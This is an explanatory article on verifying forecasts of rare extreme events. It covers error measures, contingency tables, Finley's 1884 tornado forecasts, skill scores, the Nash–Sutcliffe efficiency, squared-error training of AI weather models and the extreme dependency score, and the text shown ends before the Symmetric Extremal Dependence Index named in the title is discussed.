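# Scoring forecasts of rare extreme events: the Symmetric Extremal Dependence Index and other threshold-based scores for floods and droughts

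## What does it mean to forecast a rare event well?

Forecast verification means judging how good forecasts were by comparing them with what later happened. Meteorologists use this term, while people in other disciplines mostly say "evaluation" or "assessment". Verification applies to forecasts of temperature, rainfall, wind and river level, whether a person or a computer model makes them.

Forecasts of floods, droughts and tornadoes are hard to verify because these events hardly ever happen. In nearly every case on record the river stayed in its banks, so a forecaster can be right almost all the time and still miss every flood. Meteorologists and statisticians have proposed many scores to deal with this since the 1880s. Christopher Ferro and David Stephenson published one of them, the Symmetric Extremal Dependence Index (SEDI), in 2011 for very rare events. Like most such scores, it is calculated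 from a table of four counts.

### Average errors

Most forecasts of weather and water begin as numbers, and the obvious way to score a number is to measure how far off it was. Write f for a forecast, o for the matching observation and n for the number of pairs. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the miss in either direction:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |f − o|

The root mean square error (RMSE) squares each error before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

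RMSE = √( (1/n) Σ (f − o)² )

MAE and RMSE are both zero for perfect forecasts and have the same units as the quantity being forecast, such as metres or degrees. The online verification guide at the Centre for Australian Weather and Climate Research (CAWCR) calculates both for ten days of temperature forecasts, with errors of 6, 2, −3, 2, 4, 3, 1, −2, −4 and −1 °C. The absolute errors add up to 28, so the MAE is 2.8 °C. The squared errors add up to 100, so the RMSE is the square root of 10, or about 3.2 °C. The 6-degree error alone contributes 36 of that 100, which is why a few large misses raise RMSE more than MAE.

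On the day of that large error, the forecast was 5 °C but the temperature fell to −1 °C, the only frost of the ten days. A road crew watching for ice would have stayed at home. The average error of 2.8 degrees does not show that the forecast missed the frost.

### Turning a number into a yes or a no

The road crew needs to know whether it will freeze, and a threshold turns the forecast temperature into a yes or no. If a river floods at 4 metres, a gauge reading above 4 metres means the event happened, and a forecast above 4 metres means the forecaster predicted it. For droughts, the threshold is a low flow or a low water level, and the event is a value below it.

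Converting a forecast to a yes or no discards the size of the error. With the threshold at 4 metres, a forecast of 3.9 metres on a day that reached 4.1 is a miss, just as a forecast of 1 metre would be. Whether this matters depends on the user, so the same forecast can be good for one and poor for another. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Forecast Verification*, contrast an electricity company with a local roads authority. The company cares about the exact temperature because demand for power varies smoothly with it. The roads authority cares which side of a threshold the temperature falls on, because that decides whether to treat the roads.

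Some thresholds are fixed amounts. *Forecast Verification for the African Severe Weather Forecasting Demonstration Projects* (2014), a manual from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, uses 30, 50 or 100 mm of rain in 24 hours and winds of 20 or 30 knots. Others are quantile thresholds, which are set from the local record so that a fixed share of past values lies beyond them. In *The extreme dependency score*, Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008) studied 6,266 six-hour rainfall totals at Eskdalemuir in Scotland. Almost half the totals were zero and only about one in ten exceeded 5 mm, so 5 mm is a quantile threshold there that marks off roughly the wettest tenth.

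### The contingency table

Once forecasts and observations are both yes or no, every case falls into one of four cells. The resulting grid is a contingency table.

| | Event happened | Event did not happen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Event forecast** | hits (a) | false alarms (b) | a + b |
| **Event not forecast** | misses (c) | correct negatives (d) | c + d |
| **Total** | a + c | b + d | n |

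Filling in the cells requires rules for counting events and non-events. Under the WMO scheme, each forecast area contributes one case a day, and a single report of severe weather anywhere in the area is enough for a hit. Correct negatives are the hardest to count because a non-event has no natural boundaries in space or time. If gauges are sparse, a storm can pass between them undetected, so that a miss is recorded as a correct negative. A river gauge with daily readings avoids most of these problems because each day is one case.

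Five ratios summarise the table:

| Name | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (p) | (a + c) / n | share of all cases in which the event happened |
| Hit rate (H) | a / (a + c) | share of events that the forecaster predicted; also called recall or probability of detection |
| False-alarm rate (F) | b / (b + d) | share of non-events for which the forecaster predicted the event |
| False-alarm ratio | b / (a + b) | share of event forecasts that did not come true |
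| Frequency bias | (a + b) / (a + c) | number of event forecasts divided by number of events |

A hit rate on its own is easy to inflate, because anyone who forecasts a flood every day will have a hit rate of 1. Real forecasters face a milder form of this choice when they decide how much risk justifies a warning. From late 2008 to mid-2009, for example, the forecasting centre in Pretoria graded the risk of heavy rain in Madagascar as low, medium or high. WMO compared the grades with what happened in 211 cases, 50 of which brought more than 50 mm of rain in a day, and asked what would have happened if a user had issued a warning at each grade.

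| Warn when the risk is at least | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct negatives | H | F | False-alarm ratio | Frequency bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 35 | 34 | 15 | 127 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| medium | 31 | 18 | 19 | 143 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.98 |
| high | 13 | 4 | 37 | 157 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

The meteorology is the same in all three rows, and only the readiness to warn differs. Warning more readily raises the hit rate from 0.26 to 0.70. H is larger than F in every row, so the guidance separated wet days from dry ones to some extent. If H and F were equal, warnings would be useless because they would be just as likely on a dry day as on a wet one.

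### Sergeant Finley's tornadoes

The standard example in this field is a set of tornado forecasts from 1884. John Park Finley was a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, which at that time issued the country's weather forecasts. From March to May he declared twice a day, for each of 18 districts east of the Rocky Mountains, whether conditions were favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes. Most forecasts covered the next eight hours. As Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, recounts, Finley counted a tornado forecast as correct if a funnel cloud appeared within the district during that time. He relied on more than 800 reporting stations, and admitted that these were too few for so large a territory. The pooled results are:

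| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tornado forecast** | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| **No tornado forecast** | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley reported the percentage of forecasts that were correct. For the whole table that is (28 + 2,680) / 2,803, or 96.6%.

Two months later G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that this way of counting contained a "serious fallacy". A forecaster who predicted no tornado on all 2,803 occasions would have been right 2,752 times (98.2%) without studying the weather. In a letter to *Science* that August, a writer who signed only as "G." made the same point more rudely, writing that "an ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still average 95 per cent (quoted in Ebert and Milne, 2022, *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*).

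Finley had a lower percentage of correct forecasts than someone who never forecasts a tornado would have had. Compared with that strategy, each tornado he forecast correctly added one correct forecast, and each false alarm took one away. He had 28 correct tornado forecasts and 72 false alarms, so he finished with 44 fewer correct forecasts. To maximize the percentage correct, a forecaster should forecast a tornado only when it is more likely than not, which would hardly ever happen when tornadoes occurred in fewer than 2% of cases.

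This problem gets worse as events get rarer. The fraction correct is 1 − p(1 + B − 2H), where p is the base rate, B is the frequency bias and H is the hit rate. As p approaches zero, so does the term that depends on the forecasts. Stephenson and colleagues showed that the fraction correct tends to 1 even for random forecasts, provided the frequency bias stays finite.

The ratios from the table are more informative. The base rate is 51 / 2,803, or 0.018, well under Ebert and Milne's 5% limit for a rare event. The hit rate is 28 / 51, or 0.55, so Finley correctly forecast slightly more than half of the tornadoes, while the ignoramus would have forecast none. The frequency bias is 100 / 51, or 1.96, so he forecast tornadoes about twice as often as they occurred.

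Finley's 72 false alarms give a false-alarm rate of 72 / 2,752, or 0.026, but a false-alarm ratio of 72 / 100, or 0.72. The rate makes the errors look negligible because it divides them by all the occasions without a tornado, whereas the ratio divides them by the occasions on which Finley forecast one. Even specialists mix up the two measures. Jolliffe and Stephenson cite a survey of 26 articles that used one or both in American Meteorological Society journals between 2001 and 2007; ten departed from the accepted definitions.

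### Accuracy and skill

Was Finley any good, then? The answer turns on a distinction between accuracy and skill. Accuracy is the agreement between forecasts and observations. Skill is the improvement in accuracy over some reference forecast that takes no expertise to make. The usual way to put a number on it is:

skill = (score − reference score) / (perfect score − reference score)

A perfect forecaster gets 1, and one who only matches the reference gets 0. Jolliffe and Stephenson list the common references as random guessing, climatology (forecasting the long-term average every time), and persistence (assuming that present conditions will continue). The same formula works for MAE, whose perfect value is 0.

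Gilbert compared Finley with chance. If someone had scattered 100 tornado forecasts at random over the 2,803 occasions, about 1.8 of them would have coincided with a tornado. Finley had 28 hits, which Ebert and Milne put at a little over 15 times the number expected by chance. When correct negatives are also counted, random forecasts would have been right about 2,656 times, while Finley was right 2,708 times. The formula therefore gives a skill of (2,708 − 2,656) / (2,803 − 2,656), or roughly 0.36.

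If the reference is the ignoramus instead of chance, however, the same formula gives (2,708 − 2,752) / (2,803 − 2,752), or −0.86. Finley's forecasts are therefore clearly better than one reference and far worse than the other. The arithmetic behind the negative score is correct, but it gives a correct forecast of no tornado the same weight as a correct forecast of a tornado, and few people who live in tornado country would value the two equally.

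Ebert and Milne compare two invented forecasters. Each has 5 hits, 500 correct negatives and 6 errors, so each is 98.8% correct. The first raises 5 false alarms and misses 1 event, for a hit rate of 0.83, while the second raises 1 false alarm and misses 5 events, for a hit rate of 0.50. Ebert and Milne consider the first more skilful at forecasting severe events, because failing to predict a disaster usually does more harm than predicting one that never comes. That seems right for most tornadoes and floods, though it is a judgement about consequences and can't be derived from the counts alone. Too many false alarms can also do harm if people stop heeding the warnings.

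Within about six months of Finley's 1884 paper, Gilbert, the philosopher C. S. Peirce and the mathematician M. H. Doolittle had each proposed a measure that gives zero to forecasts unrelated to the weather, but their proposals did not settle the matter. Murphy reports that, for Finley's table, Gilbert's measure gives 0.216, Peirce's 0.523 and Doolittle's 0.142.

### Who has to live with the score

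Model developers often adjust a model until its score improves. A handbook from the Norwegian Meteorological Institute (2022) raises the question of what happens when they tune a model on one score and later compare it with other models on another. CAWCR warns, for example, that RMSE may encourage conservative forecasts because it penalizes large errors so heavily, and a model that seldom predicts conditions far from normal is a poor guide to floods.

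For people who issue warnings, scores can affect budgets and pay. When Jolliffe and Stephenson prepared the second edition of their book, staff bonuses at the UK Meteorological Office depended partly on forecast quality. In the United States, the National Weather Service has official targets for its tornado warnings, including targets for the false-alarm ratio and the probability of detection. The Commerce Department's inspector general reported in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service* (2025) that the service had met its false-alarm target in 9 of the previous 12 years but had consistently missed its detection target. As the Madagascar figures suggest, an office can usually improve either measure by warning more or less readily, but doing so makes the other worse.

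## What do MAE and RMSE miss about floods and droughts?

MAE and RMSE are the usual measures of a numerical forecast. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) counted 63 papers in the 2008 volume of *Monthly Weather Review* that summarised forecasts with an average score; 58 used squared error and 8 used absolute error. A forecast can do well on both measures and still miss every flood, partly because floods occur on so few of the days being averaged. Also, when a flood is uncertain, the forecast with the smallest expected error is usually below flood level.

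### A year with one flood

Suppose three models forecast a river's level over a year with one flood day. Model A is off by 10 cm on each of the 364 ordinary days and by 2 m on the flood day. Models B and C forecast the flood exactly but do slightly worse on the other days.

| Model | Error on ordinary days (m) | Error on the flood day (m) | MAE (m) | RMSE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.105 | 0.145 |
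| B | 0.12 | 0 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| C | 0.15 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.150 |

Model A has the lowest MAE because its 2 m miss makes up only 5% of its total absolute error. The same miss makes up 52% of its total squared error, so A ranks behind B on RMSE. But A still beats C on RMSE, so being 5 cm more accurate on quiet days can outweigh a 2 m error on the one extreme day.

How much ordinary days dominate the score therefore depends on the measure and the river. *The abuse of popular performance metrics in hydrologic modeling*, an analysis of a large sample of catchments, found that squared errors in river flow have heavy tails, so a few data points can strongly influence any score based on them. Adding or removing a single flood may then change which model looks best. MAE is less sensitive to individual events, but it can hide skill at the extremes. In *How Effective are Large Time Series Models in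 Hydrology?*, Rangaraj, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that one model predicted water levels in the Florida Everglades with only average accuracy overall but did notably well on very high and very low levels.

Squaring the errors gives droughts little weight when the forecast is of river flow. Suppose a river carries 100 cubic metres a second in a flood and 0.5 in a drought. A forecast of 90 for the flood is 10% too low, while a forecast of 1 for the drought is double the true flow. Yet the flood error adds 400 times as much to the sum of squared errors. Hydrologists who care about low flows sometimes take logarithms of the flows before calculating the error, so that equal proportional errors count equally in floods and droughts.

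### Why caution scores best

Even a forecaster who cared about nothing except floods would have to decide what number to issue when a flood is possible but unlikely. Suppose that tomorrow a river will reach 3 m with probability 10% and will otherwise stand at 1 m, and that it floods at 2.5 m. For a forecast f and an uncertain outcome Y, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

E(f − Y)² = variance of Y + (f − mean of Y)²

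The forecaster can't control the variance, so the best choice is to make the second part zero by forecasting the mean, which here is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 m. With absolute error, raising the forecast a little increases the error for every outcome below it and reduces the error for every outcome above it. The best forecast is therefore the median, with half the probability on each side, which here is 1 m. Gneiting explains that both results hold whatever the shape of the distribution.

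| Forecast issued every day | MAE (m) | RMSE (m) | Floods forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m (median) | 0.20 | 0.63 | none |
| 1.2 m (mean) | 0.36 | 0.60 | none |
| 3 m | 1.80 | 1.90 | all, with a false alarm on every other day |

The two best-scoring forecasts never predict a flood. Forecasting 3 m every day isn't useful either, because its hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 1.

The more troubling case is a forecaster who can identify the one day in five when the chance of a flood is 40%, and knows that on other days it is only 2.5%. The overall chance is still 10%. She could forecast the mean or the median for each kind of day, or she could forecast 3 m whenever the risk is high.

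| Strategy | High-risk days | Other days | MAE (m) | RMSE (m) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.8 m | 1.05 m | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0 | 0 |
| Median | 1 m | 1 m | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| Outright flood forecast | 3 m | 1 m | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.13 |

The outright forecast catches four out of five floods but has the worst MAE and RMSE. Its RMSE is even higher than that of a constant forecast of 1.2 m. A forecaster trying to minimize RMSE would signal a flood only when its probability exceeded 75%, the point at which the mean passes 2.5 m. If she were minimizing MAE, the threshold would be 50%. Neither score suits a town that wants a warning at 40%.

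The mean preserves her knowledge indirectly. She forecasts 1.8 m on risky days and 1.05 m on safe ones, so a user who lowered the alarm level from 2.5 m to 1.5 m would get the same hits and false alarms as from the outright forecast. Lowering the alarm level would not help with the median, which is 1 m every day.

Gneiting simulates an asset whose value is usually small but sometimes jumps, and shows that a constant forecast can beat an informed one when the score doesn't match the forecast. A statistician who knows the process forecasts the true mean for each day, an optimist always forecasts 5, and a pessimist always forecasts 0.05. Over 100,000 days, the statistician has the lowest squared error, 5.07 against the pessimist's 7.61, but the pessimist has the lowest absolute error, 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97. When the statistician knows in advance that forecasts will be scored on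 absolute error, she forecasts the median instead, and her absolute error falls to 0.86.

He recommends telling forecasters which score will apply, or asking them for a specific feature of the distribution and choosing a score that suits it. An average error can reward flood forecasts if it penalizes under-forecasting heavily enough. In the example with a 10% chance of flood, penalizing each metre too low 19 times as heavily as each metre too high makes 3 m the best forecast. This weighting gives the score for the 95th percentile, the level that the river has a 5% chance of exceeding.

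### The right peak on the wrong day

MAE and RMSE can penalize a forecast more for mistiming a flood peak than for missing it. Suppose a river stands at 1 m for ten days, except for a 3 m peak on day five. One model forecasts the 3 m peak on day six, and another forecasts 1 m throughout. The first is 2 m too low on day five and 2 m too high on day six, so its MAE is 0.4 m and its RMSE is 0.89 m. The second is wrong only on day five, so its MAE is 0.2 m and its RMSE is 0.63 m. Both scores favor the second forecast, though most people would prefer the first.

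Meteorologists call this the double penalty, a name that *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) traces to a 2008 paper by Ebert. It applies in space as well as time. A forecast that puts a storm one valley away from where it occurs is penalized once for missing the storm and again for predicting a false one. Electricity forecasters have the same problem with surges in demand. *Review of Low Voltage Load Forecasting* (2021) describes how a flat forecast can score better than one that gets a peak's height and length right but places it half an hour early.

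Converting the forecasts to yes or no does not remove the problem. In a daily contingency table, the late peak counts as one miss and one false alarm, while the flat forecast counts as only one miss. Kim, Seo and Choi (2024) make a similar complaint in *ACE Metric* that the critical success index, which divides hits by the total of hits, misses and false alarms, treats a weather map as entirely wrong if the forecast is one pixel out of place. This is true only for an event one pixel wide, since a larger one would still overlap with the forecast. Similarly, a 60-day drought that arrives a day later than forecast still overlaps with the forecast on 59 days, so the double penalty matters much less for droughts than for flash floods.

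One response is to measure timing separately. *A Hybrid Machine Learning Framework for Improved Short-Term Peak-Flow Forecasting* (2026) subtracts the time of the observed peak from that of the forecast peak, in six-hour steps, so a positive result means a late forecast. Another is to compare the fraction of a neighbourhood where the event was forecast with the fraction where it occurred, without requiring a match at each point. This reduces the penalty but doesn't always remove it. *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect Forecast Error* (2026) found that both neighbourhood scores it examined still favour forecasts that are too uniform, the Brier divergence score more so than the fractions score.

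### Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency

Hydrologists often report squared error in a rescaled form, the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which Nash and Sutcliffe introduced in 1970:

NSE = 1 − Σ(f − o)² / Σ(o − ō)²

Here ō is the mean of the observations. NSE is a skill score with that mean as its reference, so a negative value means the forecasts were worse than forecasting the mean every day. It has no units, so hydrologists can compare forecasts for a creek with forecasts for a large river. It remains in standard use, for instance in the streamflow forecasting papers *RiverFormer* (2026) and *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong* (2026). But the mean can be too easy to beat. Where snowmelt raises the river every spring, a model can get a high NSE just by forecasting the usual flow for the time of year.

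For a single river and period, the denominator is the same for every model, so NSE ranks models exactly as RMSE does. Gupta, Kling and colleagues (2009), in *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria*, worked out what this means for floods by splitting the score into three parts:

NSE = 2αr − α² − β²

In this formula r is the correlation between forecasts and observations, α is the standard deviation of the forecasts divided by that of the observations, and β is the difference between their means in units of the observed standard deviation. An ideal model's forecasts would vary as much as the river's flow, so α would be 1. But for a given r, NSE is highest when α = r, which is below 1 for any real model. The score therefore favours forecasts that vary too little, with peaks too low and low flows too high.

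The forecaster who can pick out high-risk days is an example of this effect. Her mean forecasts and her outright flood forecasts contain the same information, and both have a correlation of 0.5 with the river level. The mean forecasts have half the standard deviation of the river level and an NSE of 0.25. The outright forecasts catch 80% of the floods but have an NSE of −0.56, a lower score than forecasting 1.2 m every day would get. The low score is partly justified, because she forecasts floods twice as often as they happen. But even a model with the right mean and variability has an NSE of only 2r − 1, where r is the correlation, so its NSE is negative whenever r is below 0.5.

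Whether such a forecast counts as biased depends on whether days are grouped by simulated or observed flow. Gupta and colleagues fitted a model to the Pitten River in Austria by maximising NSE. When they grouped days by simulated flow, the observed flow rose by 0.96 units for each simulated unit, close to the ideal of 1. When they grouped days by observed flow, the simulated flow rose by only 0.77 units for each observed unit. The first comparison is useful for deciding whether to trust today's forecast. The second tests whether the model can forecast a flood when one occurs, and here the model falls short. However, scoring only the days with floods would create other problems.

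Many hydrologists have nevertheless chosen NSE for flood work because squaring emphasises large errors. Mizukami, Rakovec and colleagues (2019) tested this reasoning in *On the choice of calibration metrics for “high-flow” estimation using hydrologic models*. They fitted two models to 492 river basins across the United States, using several scores, and then checked the models on ten earlier years. Fitting to NSE gave estimates of each year's highest flow that were more than 20% worse than fitting directly to those peaks. High flows strongly influence NSE, but when a model can't reproduce their timing reliably, forecasting smaller ones reduces the penalty.

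Models fitted directly to annual peaks did worse on other features of the flow, including, for one of the two models, the total volume of high flows. A compromise is the Kling–Gupta efficiency, which Gupta and colleagues proposed in the same 2009 paper. It combines correlation, variability and mean flow without scoring a model higher for reducing its variability to match its correlation. Switching from NSE to this score improved estimates of annual peaks by about 5% in one model and 10% in the other. But both models underestimated rare floods whichever score Mizukami and colleagues used to fit them.

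Averaging NSE over many rivers or periods changes the best forecast again. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2026), in *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss*, show that the forecast with the best expected average is a weighted mean that gives less weight to outcomes with a wide spread. If a flood year has nine times the variance of a quiet year, the same squared error counts nine times as much in the quiet year. When the forecaster does not know which kind of year is coming, this weighting pulls the best forecast further from the flood. The difference from ordinary squared error fades for long records whose spread is predictable.

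### Does training on squared error weaken extremes?

The choice of score matters even more when it is used to train a model. Developers adjust a machine-learning model to reduce a score called the "loss", which for AI weather models is usually mean squared error. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) derives the same result for these models as Gupta and colleagues did for rivers. If the forecasts have a correlation of 0.6 with the real weather, the loss is lowest when they vary 0.6 times as much as the weather does. Fine detail is the hardest to predict, so it fades first, and the forecast map looks blurred.

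Subich and colleagues tested this on GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. As an earlier, coarser version of the model trained, the strength of weather patterns about 400 km across in its forecasts closely followed how well it could predict them, as the theory implies. They then continued training GraphCast with a modified loss that no longer rewards weakening. The original model made tropical cyclones too weak, increasingly so at longer range, and the modified model largely corrected this. Both models placed the storms equally well, which suggests that the original was weakening storms whose position it could predict. The modified model also gave more realistic wind extremes, but the original's temperature extremes were already realistic, so squared error does not damage every kind of extreme equally.

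Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ExtremeCast*, reach a similar conclusion by another route, which they present as a proof. Minimising squared error is equivalent to fitting a normal distribution, they begin, but the highest temperature on a map is the maximum of many values and follows a skewed extreme-value distribution, the Gumbel distribution. They derive the loss that fits this distribution:

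loss = z + e^(−z) + log σ, where z = (observed maximum − forecast maximum) / σ

Here σ sets the width of the distribution. The loss is lowest when the forecast is right, but it rises faster for forecasts that are too high than for ones that are too low. With a true maximum of 40 °C and σ of 1 °C, the loss is 0.107 above its minimum for a forecast of 39.5 °C and 0.149 above it for a forecast of 40.5 °C. Xu and colleagues infer that a model will tend to err on the low side, and hence that squared error leads to underestimated extremes.

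The inference does not follow, because the lopsided loss is the Gumbel loss, and the models they criticise train on squared error, which is 0.25 for either forecast. If anything, squared error favours higher forecasts than the Gumbel loss does. For a maximum that follows a Gumbel distribution of known width, the Gumbel loss is lowest at the most likely value, while squared error is lowest at the mean, which is about 0.58σ higher. The problem does not require skewness either, since Subich and colleagues derive their shrinkage for normal distributions, which are symmetric.

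The conclusion is still right for many forecasts, and the simpler argument about means explains why. Suppose tomorrow's high will be 40 °C in one of two towns and 30 °C in the other, and each town is equally likely to be the hotter one. Forecasting 35 °C for both gives the lowest expected squared error, but the highest temperature in the forecast is then 35 °C, even though one town is certain to reach 40 °C. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that the highest temperatures in such forecasts are too low, but that also follows from the argument about means, so the evidence doesn't support their derivation in particular.

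Xu and colleagues' replacement loss, Exloss, doesn't depend on the derivation. It penalizes a model more for underestimating an extreme. In the derivation, the penalty is 100/81 times the squared error, or about 23% extra. For the river with a 10% chance of flood, that would raise the best forecast from 1.2 m to only 1.24 m. The multiplier would have to be 27 to raise it to the flood level of 2.5 m. A change of 23% may still help a model whose forecasts are already close, and Xu and colleagues report better scores for extremes with Exloss.

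### What the average errors keep

MAE and RMSE do keep the size of each error, which threshold-based scores discard, even for hits. If a river floods at 2.5 m, a forecast of 2.6 m is a hit whether the river then reaches 2.7 m or 6 m. The absolute error is 0.1 m in the first case and 3.4 m in the second, and RMSE gives the larger error even more weight than MAE does. A forecast of 2.6 m would give a town behind a 4 m levee no reason to evacuate, but the contingency table would still record a hit if the river reached 6 m.

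## Why do ordinary yes/no scores fall towards zero as events become rarer?

The same rainfall forecasts can score well for moderate rain and close to zero for downpours, even if they still predict downpours far better than chance. As the threshold that defines an event rises, most scores calculated from the contingency table fall towards zero because the number of hits usually falls faster than the number of events.

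### Three scores from 1884

In their replies to Finley, Gilbert and Peirce proposed three scores that meteorologists still use. Gilbert's first is now called the critical success index (CSI) or threat score:

CSI = a / (a + b + c)

It leaves out correct negatives, so a long run of quiet days can't inflate it. Finley's CSI is 28/123, or 0.23.

Gilbert's second score, now called the equitable threat score (ETS), subtracts the number of hits expected by chance, a_r = (a + b)(a + c)/n:

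ETS = (a − a_r) / (a + b + c − a_r)

Finley's forecasts score 0.216 on the ETS. They score 0.36 on what is now called the Heidke skill score, which also counts correct negatives. The Heidke score always equals 2 × ETS / (1 + ETS), so the two rise and fall together.

Peirce subtracted the false-alarm rate from the hit rate:

Peirce skill score = H − F

Finley's Peirce score is 0.55 − 0.03, or 0.52, so his false alarms hardly lower it. Forecasting a tornado every time, or never, gives a score of zero.

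### Rain at Eskdalemuir

Stephenson and colleagues calculated several such scores for forecasts of the 6,266 rainfall totals from Eskdalemuir between 1998 and 2003. The forecasts came from the UK Met Office's regional weather model, at the grid point nearest the gauge. For comparison, they scored six-hour persistence forecasts and random forecasts.

They first recalibrated the forecasts. About a tenth of the observed totals exceeded 5 mm, so for that threshold they counted a forecast as a "yes" if it was among the wettest tenth of forecasts, whatever amount it gave. This makes the number of forecast events equal the number of observed events, and tests whether the model can pick out the wettest periods, regardless of whether it gets the amounts right. Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, found that the raw forecasts predicted rain above low thresholds about 20% too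 often and rain above 4 mm about 10% too rarely.

As the threshold rose, the hit rate and false-alarm rate fell towards zero, as did the ETS and the Peirce score for all three kinds of forecast. The Met Office forecasts still beat persistence, and persistence still beat chance, but the differences in score became hard to see.

The odds ratio went the other way. It divides the odds of a warning when the event happens by the odds of a warning when it doesn't:

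odds ratio = ad / (bc)

Random forecasts have an odds ratio of 1. As the threshold rose, the odds ratio of the Met Office forecasts kept growing with no sign of a limit, while that of persistence forecasts levelled off.

### How fast the hits disappear

Suppose forecasters predict an event in a share p of all cases, and it happens in the same share. Hits then make up a share p of all cases if the forecasts are perfect, and p × p, or p², if they are random. For real forecasts, the share is usually between these two values.

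Ferro, in *Verifying deterministic forecasts of extreme events*, explains how to describe the middle ground. First, replace every forecast and every observation with −ln of the share of values that exceed it. A value in the top 10% becomes at least 2.3, and one in the top 1% at least 4.6. On this scale, a hit is a case in which the smaller of the two numbers exceeds −ln p. If forecast and observation always match, the smaller number exceeds a level z with probability e^(−z), which gives a share of hits equal to p. If they are unrelated, the probability is e^(−2z), which gives p². Extreme-value theory, in a form that Ledford and Tawn published in 1996, implies that under weak conditions the probability falls roughly as e^(−z/η), so that for small p

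share of hits = κ p^(1/η)

Here κ is a constant and η measures how strongly the forecasts and observations are linked at the extremes. It is 1/2 for random forecasts and 1 for perfect ones. Dividing by p gives the hit rate, H = κ p^(1/η − 1), which falls to zero as p does whenever η is below 1.

Suppose, for example, that the share of hits is p^1.2. In 100,000 cases the results would be:

| Base rate | Events | Hits | Hits expected by chance | H | CSI | ETS | Peirce | Odds ratio |
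|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 6,310 | 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 40 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 398 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 108 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 25 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 447 |

The forecaster catches 63% of the common events but 25% of the rarest, and the CSI falls from 0.46 to 0.14. However, the ratio of hits to the number expected by chance rises from about 6 to about 250.

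Rarer events are harder to forecast in the sense that forecasters miss a larger share of them, but the advantage over guessing grows. In 2004, Göber and colleagues found that the Peirce score of their rainfall forecasts fell as the threshold increased, while the odds ratio rose. They treated the fall as an artefact and took the rise as a sign that heavy rain has clearer precursors. Stephenson and colleagues showed that any forecasts with η between 1/2 and 1 should produce both trends, so the rising odds ratio is weak evidence about precursors. They still find the physical idea reasonable, because heavy rain often comes from large storms that a model can predict, while light rain falls almost at random.

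Two models can still be compared fairly at the same threshold when the event is rare and their scores are low. Once both are recalibrated, misses equal false alarms and the base rate is fixed, so the hit rate H determines the whole table. The CSI is then H / (2 − H), and the ETS, the Peirce score and the odds ratio also rise with H, so all four scores rank the models the same way. Comparing scores across thresholds can mislead, as can taking a CSI of 0.14 as a sign of poor forecasting without considering how rare the event was.

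The formulas alone do not force the scores to zero. A model that caught half of all events at every threshold would keep a CSI of about 0.33 however rare the event. In 2008 Stephenson and colleagues knew of no documented weather forecasting system whose hit rate stayed constant as events became rarer.

They also assumed that the frequency bias stays finite, meaning that the number of warnings per event does not grow without limit. But the Peirce score encourages forecasters to issue ever more warnings per event. Baggio and Muzy (2026) point out in *Forecasting rare exceedance events* that forecasters with well-calibrated probabilities maximise the score by warning whenever the chance of the event exceeds its base rate. For a one-in-1,000 flood, that means warning at any risk above 0.1%. If forecasts and river levels follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, the Peirce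 score under this policy climbs towards 1 as the flood gets rarer, but the number of false alarms per flood grows without limit.

### The extreme dependency score

Stephenson and colleagues proposed to measure how fast the hits disappear. They adapted a statistic that Coles, Heffernan and Tawn had devised in 1999 for pairs of extreme values, and called it the extreme dependency score (EDS):

EDS = 2 ln p / ln(a/n) − 1, where p is the base rate

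If the share of hits is p^1.2, then ln(a/n) is 1.2 × ln p, and the EDS is 2/1.2 − 1, or 0.67, in every row of the table above. In general, the EDS tends to 2η − 1 as events become rarer, which is 0 for random forecasts and 1 for perfect ones.

At Eskdalemuir, the EDS settled at about 0.65 for the Met Office forecasts and 0.35 for persistence forecasts, at thresholds below 5 mm. Ferro and Stephenson later recalculated the Met Office score without the random noise that the first study had added to separate tied rainfall totals, and it again approached about two-thirds.

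The model's EDS of two-thirds describes how quickly its hit rate falls as downpours become rarer, not the share of downpours it caught. Stephenson and Ferro, in *Verification of Extreme Weather*, show that the hit rate falls in proportion to p^k, where p is the event's frequency and k = (1 − EDS)/(1 + EDS). An EDS of two-thirds gives k = 0.2, so each time the event becomes ten times rarer, the hit rate falls to 63% of its previous value. It falls to about a third for persistence forecasts, where k is 0.48, and to a tenth for random forecasts. As a benchmark, if forecasts and observations follow a joint normal distribution, the EDS approaches the correlation between them as events become rarer.

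The limit leaves out the constant κ, which can matter in practice. Suppose one model has a hit rate of 0.5 × p^0.1 and another has a hit rate of p^0.2. The first has the better limit, 0.82 against 0.67, but it correctly forecasts fewer events than the second unless the events are rarer than about one in 1,000. A town that wants warnings of floods that occur on one day in 100 should therefore prefer the second model.

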